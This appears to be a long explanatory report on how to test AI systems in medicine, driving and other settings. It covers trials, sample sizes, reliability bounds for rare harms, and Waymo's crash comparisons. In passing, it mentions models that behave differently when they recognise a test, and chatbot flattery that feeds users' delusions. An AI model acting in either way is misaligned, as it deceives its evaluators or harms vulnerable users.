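Once doctors act on a model's alerts, patient records become a less reliable test of the model. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. If the definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, the alert can look correct because it prompted them. But if early antibiotics prevent organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition, and the alert will count as a false alarm even though it helped.

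The most worrying case is when the harm a model causes makes it look better. Suppose doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients whom a model predicts will die. Some who would have survived with treatment then die, and their deaths count as correct predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is about models of this kind. High accuracy after release is therefore not enough to show that a model is helping.

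Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) assessed it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly what Epic had reported, and the new version beat the old one at every site. False alarms were still common. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

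These figures depend on incomplete records. The definition of sepsis included only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it missed any case that nobody recognised and treated. Wong, Currey and colleagues accept that alerts may have prompted some of those orders and so inflated the model's accuracy, although the overall rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version was introduced. They did not study whether the model reduced deaths.

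One way to avoid the feedback is to run a model silently, without showing clinicians its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the new version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, with scores produced every 15 minutes. Under three established definitions of sepsis, applied to the same patients, the share with sepsis was 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9%, and the model's AUC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. The same model can therefore appear fairly good or excellent depending only on the definition used. A silent run also can't show what clinicians would have done with the alerts.

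A randomised test of the original model did examine this at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. For some emergency patients, the model displayed a warning flag in their records and notified a pharmacist. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* reports that these patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent 24.1 of 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the test, told Case Western Reserve University that studies of the score in isolation did not reflect how hospitals would use it. This is a fair criticism, because a mediocre predictor can still help if it brings a pharmacist to the right patient sooner. But the test took place at a single centre, and it can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist because it combined them.

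Alerts can also affect patients who never trigger one. Michigan's hospital paused the original model's alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. If a nurse checks a false alarm while another patient waits for pain relief, the delay is a spillover from the system, and AUC does not measure it.

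### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial avoided several of these problems. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to either this process or one that used AI. The AI system sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Some are tumours that the readers missed, and others grew too late for anyone to see at the screening. Counting them takes a long time, so the trial, which enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, did not publish its final results until January 2026.

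*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women. Those screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and those screened without it had 1.76, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did, because the interval's upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20. This is good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse by this measure, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

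The trial validates a physical outcome in a way that a test on archived images could not. It measured whether women developed cancer between screenings, which could be observed regardless of the software's score. It also covered the whole screening process, including radiologists who might trust the AI too much or too little, and compared it with the care that women would otherwise have received. The results support a claim about how the two compare without requiring a theory of how tumours grow.

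AI-supported screening also found more cancers, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This figure needs some care. It is approximately

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

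so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. With AI it comes to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had reduced interval cancers by the same amount but found no extra cancers at screening, sensitivity would have been 5.0/(5.0 + 1.55), or 76.3%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening.

Most of those cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The European panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble). That is plausible, but finding out whether early detection helped would require following the women for many more years. The trial's main outcome was also not death from breast cancer, which screening is ultimately meant to prevent. A comparison of this kind can't show whether radiologists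 who rely on AI for a decade will become worse at reading mammograms without it.

### Clinicians' errors and patients' health in Kenya

The tool Njeri used is called AI Consult. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, built it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and gives a green, yellow or red response. A red response appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician makes the final decision.

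*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a study that Penda carried out with OpenAI, which paid for it. The study covered 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. It ran silently for the others, so that the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Then 108 doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

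The doctors often disagreed. Agreement between two doctors on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They didn't know which visits had used AI, so random disagreement should be more likely to obscure a real difference than to create a false one. A more serious worry is that they were judging notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better notes. Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, although fuller notes can also reflect a more careful examination.

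The evidence on patient outcomes was much weaker. Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients had no outcome on record. Response rates were almost the same in both groups, which is mildly reassuring, but the patients who answered could still have differed from those who didn't. Every clinician with access to the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the quality of their care.

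A larger effort to measure patients' health followed almost at once. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of nearly the same tool at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The researchers recruited patients specifically for the trial and lost track of only 90 of 9,702, so missing records were no longer a major problem.

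Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the result because the trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than individual patients, which left the groups very uneven in size at some clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients than others, the raw percentages are misleading. Neither result is statistically significant, and any benefit within two weeks was probably modest.

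Quality of care, as judged by experts, improved again. The odds that they rated diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. Several explanations could reconcile this with the main result. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Some of the errors that experts count may matter little, and others may do harm only later. A missed heart defect, for instance, may not cause a treatment failure within 14 days. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side, so those with AI may have passed on what they learned, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

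Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary because reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to it, but they write in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Experts judged 42 of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians could ignore bad advice, which probably helped prevent harm, but they also ignored much sound advice.

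### How many people a trial needs

The Kenyan trial was large by most standards, yet it recorded only six deaths. To see what a trial of deaths would require, suppose that 2.0% of patients die without an AI system and 1.8% die with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a useless system would appear to make a difference in only one trial in 20. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Here the part in square brackets is about 0.0373 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is about 73,000. The trial needs 146,000 people, and it would still miss a real effect one time in five.

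The difference between the rates is squared, so small effects are very expensive to detect:

| Rate without the system | Rate with the system | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.9% | 300,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 744,000 |

By the same formula, a trial the size of the one in Kenya, with about 4,700 people in each group, could reliably detect a drop in the treatment failure rate from 2.0% only if the rate fell to about 1.3% or lower.

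Randomising clinicians instead of patients raises the required sample size further, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician sees m patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the sample size n must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 91 patients per clinician, roughly the Kenyan average, and a correlation of 0.01, the required sample rises from 73,000 patients to about 139,000. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial.

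A trial can measure a tool's effect on deaths when deaths are common enough and hospitals already record them. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of sepsis screening that followed about 60,000 hospital patients, with death in hospital within 90 days as its main outcome. Trials this large are realistic for a health service testing one important tool, but not for a software company testing every new version.

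### Test scores and laboratory results

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are far cheaper than trials. They measure the text a language model produces, and someone then has to infer what people could do with it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. The study was motivated by concern that chatbots could help inexperienced people misuse biology. Leading models had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of practical tasks. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading language models, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the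 main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the group without them (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it couldn't rule out a substantial effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps. The models may therefore have helped, but much less than their test scores had suggested.

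In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. The two findings are compatible because these tasks do not require manual skill. Someone who had seen only the computer results would probably have overestimated the physical effect.

Both studies also show how quickly such evidence ages. Hong and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2025, and much more capable ones are now available. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time. Their trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o and appeared in print more than a year later. A randomised trial can do without a world model (W) while it is running, but applying its results to a new AI model, clinic or country requires one, because it depends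 on assumptions about what has stayed the same.

### What trials can settle

Trials work best for outcomes that are fairly common, appear soon and happen to people whom researchers can follow. The makers of a delivery robot could randomly assign streets to robots or couriers and compare the number of minor collisions over a few months. The owner of many flats could randomly assign them to an AI letting agent or a human one and compare how long the flats stay empty and how often tenants complain. With enough streets or flats, the results would support a claim that one option does better on those measures, in those places and with that version of the software.

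The comparison is misleading if the system also affects the control group. Suppose an AI agent fills its flats five days sooner, but only by winning tenants from the control flats, which then fill five days later. The trial will show a ten-day advantage, even though the average flat is empty for as long as before. Researchers could randomise whole cities, but they would then have perhaps 20 cities to compare instead of thousands of flats. For effects on a national housing market or on public opinion, there may be no unaffected group to compare.

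Researchers with enough money and patience can measure some delayed outcomes, as the Swedish trial shows, but developers who replace their models every few months will not wait four years for results. They will tend to rely on quick proxies, which have the same risks as any incomplete objective.

A trial also can't compare harms that nobody records. Penda let any staff member report any safety concern, so it didn't need a complete list of possible harms in advance. Its reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. But a harm is reported only if someone notices it and suspects a connection with the visit, which is easier for an allergic reaction the same afternoon than for a tumour three years later.

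## How much testing would show that serious harm is rare?

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers linked no death or hospital admission to the AI tool among about 4,700 patients whose clinicians could use it. But a tool that seriously harmed one patient in 1,600 would still have had about a 5% chance of producing the same result. This calculation works for any system that has not yet failed.

Suppose that each use of a system has the same probability λ of causing serious harm, whatever happened in the other uses. The chance of n uses in a row without harm is

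(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run this long without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. To show that the rate is below λ, a test needs about 3/λ uses without a failure. The makers of a delivery robot would need three million deliveries without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that it injures someone on fewer than one delivery in a million.

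### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show that its injury rate was no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

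Many good cars would fail the 275-million-mile test. If a car's true death rate is r times the human rate, its chance of getting through without a death is 0.05^r. A car twice as safe as human drivers would pass only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. Allowing a few deaths makes the test fairer but longer. The standard calculation for rare events gives these distances for showing that the death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles:

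| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers can take much longer. If the cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile, a test would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take the 100 cars about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as fixed. That rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had since fallen.

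*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the multi-billion-mile estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The choice of method matters if driverless cars are far safer than human drivers. It makes little difference to the 11-billion-mile estimate, because cars 20% safer than human drivers would have about 100 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to work well.

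RAND concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. A large commercial fleet can cover hundreds of millions of miles, as driverless taxis have begun to do, but passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence is being collected.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a stricter standard, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the formula above, showing that a system meets the standard would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for 1,000 units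 running together. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement for critical systems at around one failure per 100 million hours, and writes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. Showing even that rate would take one unit about 34,000 years without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways to avoid so much testing. They calculated that the known shortcuts fail, though they did not prove that no shortcut could work. One known shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would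 have to wait about 340,000 years just for the twenty-third fault to appear.

Testing has diminishing returns because common faults appear early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failure.

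Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli showed that finding out whether the failures are independent takes as much testing as a single highly reliable program would. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

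Versions written by separate teams can fail together more often than chance would predict, even if the teams don't copy each other's mistakes, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that every version fails on one in 100 of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 100 million, but they actually do so on one in a million. The same problem could arise when one AI model checks another's work, especially if both learned from similar data. Littlewood and Strigini accept that extra versions improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

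They also calculated how much confidence a developer's past success justifies. If all n products built with a method were satisfactory, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product is satisfactory is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the eleventh product has about an 8% chance of falling short. A product's own failure-free record is similarly modest evidence. If it has run for t hours without failure, and we have no other information, the chance that it runs another t hours without failure is 50%.

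Such reliable systems may still exist. American telephone switches containing complex software reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers might build something so reliable but would not know it until after very extensive use. Aviation certifiers were already leaving software out of the numerical requirement because they did not trust any method of measuring its reliability. They instead checked that developers had followed good practice, which falls far short of demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

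Engineers can also rely less on software. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so the plant needed other protection as well. About 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support that figure. Testing could also show that some slow systems meet Butler and Finelli's much stricter target. They found that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run ten a second, the testing would take 16 days, as long as someone can judge the answers that fast. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one useful case, though unlikely to be practical in all.

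### What the bound takes for granted

Many AI systems could easily accumulate the hours, because software running in a million places at once runs for a total of 3 billion hours in about four months. But the formula gives the right answer only if the test resembles real use, the system stays the same, failures are independent and someone recognises every failure.

The operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why it matters with a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both count correctly, but neither uses the mix of animals found in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs. The program's accuracy there is 90.7%.

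For harm, the effect of a wrong profile has a simple limit. If no situation is more than c times as common in use as in testing, then

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in testing

Suppose it snowed during 1% of a robot's test deliveries and snows during 10% of its deliveries in a new city. Then c is 10, and the upper limit rises from 3/n to 30/n. If it never snowed during the tests, c has no finite value and the tests give no upper limit.

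Wiesbrock proposes that engineers write the profile down by listing the features of the operating domain, such as weather, track and signals for a driverless train, and stating how common each option is and how the options depend on one another. Software then turns this into a full probability model that can generate representative tests and calculate how many are needed. This is practical where engineers can list the features and measure or estimate how common they are. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe "open contexts" where they can't, because some conditions are unknown or unknowable in advance and the domain shifts over time. The software that rents out flats works in an open context, since its inputs include anything a stranger might write.

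*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights a model's results on different kinds of task by how often users ask for them, then estimates the chance of a given number of future tasks without failure. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. The paper acknowledges that this isn't true of agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones. If an AI letting agent misreads a landlord's instructions on Monday and stores the mistake, it may repeat the mistake in every message that week, so a thousand messages would be closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

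Dependence between failures can even make a long clean record weaker evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models an assessor who isn't sure that failures are independent. As clean results accumulate, the confidence the assessor can safely claim rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run could mean that the system is reliable or that its conditions have stayed easy, as they might for a robot that makes a million deliveries in one dry summer.

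Updates are a problem because the record comes from the old version. If developers replace the model behind a letting agent every month, no version has more than a month of evidence. Researchers have found ways to carry evidence across a change by assuming that the new version is probably an improvement, but that assumption needs justification. Even without an update, test results don't show how a model will behave in use if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

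Finally, someone has to notice the failures. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, explains that every test needs an "oracle", a person or program that judges whether each run succeeded, and that the oracle can judge only what it can observe. If testers recognise a fraction s of serious failures, a record with none supports an upper limit of only

λ ≈ 3/(s × n)

If testers recognise only one failure in 100, they need 100 times as many trials as they would if they recognised every failure. The share they recognise, s, may be close to 1 for a robot that knocks people over, but very small for an agent that misleads tenants about their rights, because the tenants don't know they have been misled.

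### Starting from prior confidence

Littlewood and Strigini saw that short tests could support strong claims only if the assessor already had strong reasons to trust the system. Bayesian statistics can combine such reasons with test results, but it normally requires a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one in full. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the parts they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the system meets its design target". The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior fitting this statement would give after the test.

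With no failures, the calculation is short. Let b be the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out, ε the stricter rate that the designers aimed for, and a the initial confidence that they achieved it. The most pessimistic prior puts probability a exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is

a e^(−εn) / [a e^(−εn) + (1 − a) e^(−bn)]

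Suppose b is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the designers aimed for a tenth of it. An assessor who starts 90% confident reaches 95% after 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. One who starts 50% confident needs 300 million miles, and one who starts 95% confident needs no test miles. Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the starting confidence, a, which the assessor has to support with design reviews, component tests and experience of similar systems. That may be possible for a new version of a railway signal, but there is little comparable experience for a new kind of AI agent.

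The method also depends on what the records contain. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. It can make two kinds of mistake, intervening when it shouldn't and failing to intervene when it should. They considered a case where the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake, and calculated how many more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence. If the records showed which kind of mistake it was, the answer was about 10 trillion. If they showed only that a mistake had occurred, the answer was about 1,000 times smaller. An assessor with the poorer records would therefore trust the monitor too soon while believing they were being cautious.

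This is because different mistakes can be evidence of different things. Suppose the assessor's evidence is consistent with a good monitor never missing a danger. One missed danger would then show that this monitor isn't good, and in the worst case no number of later successes could restore confidence. Salako and Muhammad got a finite answer only by assuming that even good monitors sometimes make each kind of mistake. Their figures are illustrative and don't convert the monitor's errors into injuries per mile. But companies that count "incidents" with AI agents should heed this warning, because a single total can combine late replies with fraud.

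### Simulated trials

Simulation makes it easier to run many trials, but failures that are rare in reality are also rare in an accurate simulation. Suppose that a robot hits someone on one crossing in a million, always because a cyclist comes round the corner just as it sets off. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million simulated crossings.

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous situations common in the simulation, then correcting for their added frequency. In importance sampling, a common version, each result gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often situation x occurs in reality and q(x) is how often it occurs in the simulation. If a cyclist comes round the corner at the wrong moment on one real crossing in 100,000, the designers can put one in every simulated crossing. If the robot hits a tenth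 of these cyclists, 900 runs are enough to estimate that share with the same 10% precision. Multiplying the share by the weight, 1/100,000, gives the collision rate per real crossing.

Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used such methods to test complete driverless systems, and that these methods typically need validated models or detailed data. The estimate in the example depends on the assumed frequency of the cyclist. If the cyclist actually appears on one crossing in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more runs would make it more precise without correcting it. The estimate would also leave out collisions with a child, because the designers put a cyclist in every run. Models of the operating domain like Wiesbrock's could provide better frequencies, but only for situations that someone has included.

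Robotics teams can also correct a simulator with a few real trials. They run a robot arm in 10,000 simulated tasks, then repeat 100 of the tasks with the real arm and measure how far the simulator was wrong:

estimated success rate = average over all simulated tasks + average of (real − simulated) over the repeated tasks

Suppose the arm succeeds in 90% of the simulated tasks. Of the 100 tasks repeated in reality, five succeed only in simulation and one succeeds only in reality, so the simulator overstates the success rate by about 4 percentage points. The estimated real success rate is therefore 86%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 100 real trials alone would give a standard error of about 3.5 points, so adding the simulator improves precision about as much as another 100 real trials would. The calculation assumes that the repeated tasks are a random sample of those the arm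 will face. It doesn't require an accurate simulator, though a less accurate one saves fewer real trials.

For rare harms, the simulator saves few real trials. Suppose the simulator and the real arm agree in all 100 repeated tasks. By the zero-failure formula, they could still disagree in up to 3% of tasks, and every one of those could be a real accident that the simulator missed. To show in this way that such accidents happen on fewer than one task in a million, the team would need about three million real trials in which the two agreed. The method is good for measuring whether an arm succeeds 86% or 90% of the time, but it can't show that the arm almost never injures anyone unless the team has another reason to trust the simulator.

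### Harms that nobody counts

These methods can support a useful claim in a bounded domain. Suppose a delivery robot keeps to mapped pavements in one city, its software stays fixed, and the company reliably learns of every pedestrian injury that needs hospital treatment. After three million deliveries without such an injury, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million deliveries for that city and software version. Good prior evidence might allow the same claim after fewer deliveries. The claim is well short of certainty, but it is more informative than a finding that robots do better than couriers.

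The company can count any serious injury near a robot, whatever the cause, so it doesn't have to predict every kind of accident. It can also estimate how often new kinds will occur, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next delivery brings a kind of accident never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of deliveries. If 12 kinds of accident have each happened once in three million deliveries, the estimate is four in a million. This works only if people recognise unforeseen harms when they happen.

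Harms that never enter the record are different. Suppose we want to compare a high rate of some harm with a low one. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(record if the rate is high) / P(record if the rate is low)

If the harm leaves no trace in the record, the record is equally likely in both cases. The last fraction is then 1, and the odds don't change, however large n is. They can change only if we assume a link between the hidden harm and something in the record.

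For example, the owner of the letting agent might count unpaid rent, complaints and days without a tenant over three million lettings. The results could be excellent even if the agent had been steering families with children away from certain streets, because no single applicant could see the pattern. Similarly, good user ratings from billions of conversations give no upper bound on how often a chatbot's flattery has fed someone's delusions. Once people suspect such a harm, they can define it and begin to count, but n starts again from zero unless old records happen to contain the right information.

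## What has testing established about driverless cars?

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes both the crashes and the mileage of its driverless taxis, which makes them a good test of how much a long record can establish. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires cars to drive without a death. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

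### How Waymo makes the comparison

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo uses these reports to count its crashes. Waymo includes crashes that were someone else's fault, and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone inside or outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases on human drivers also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. If a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison with human drivers doesn't include that crash.

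The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and the total mileage includes all of them. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo then adjusts for place, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city:

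human benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate there)

Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight in the centre. If they do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs, they average 3.5. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with 6.5, the rate human drivers would average if they split their driving the same way. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

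The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. This is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

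Waymo's researchers published these methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. A second extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The result has changed little since the first paper, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

### Minor injuries, serious injuries and deaths

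| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

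The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but assume the human rates are exact. Including chance variation in the human counts would hardly widen the intervals, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. The intervals also leave out errors in the adjustments, which could matter more.

Most of the 183 injury crashes involved less serious injuries, and the reduction in those crashes alone was about 81%. Crashes at intersections fell most, from an expected 404 to 15. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and made up almost half of Waymo's total.

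The evidence on serious injuries is strong but rests on three crashes. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report. One missing case would lower the reduction in these crashes from 95% to 93%, so a missing report is unlikely to change the conclusion.

The data don't show whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths because, it says, its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but it can't reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

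### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tested Waymo's result in another way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. This avoids estimating how many of human drivers' crashes go unreported, but the judgements are subjective. Only 22% of the crashes met the test, even though doubtful cases were counted as meeting it, which makes the automated cars look worse.

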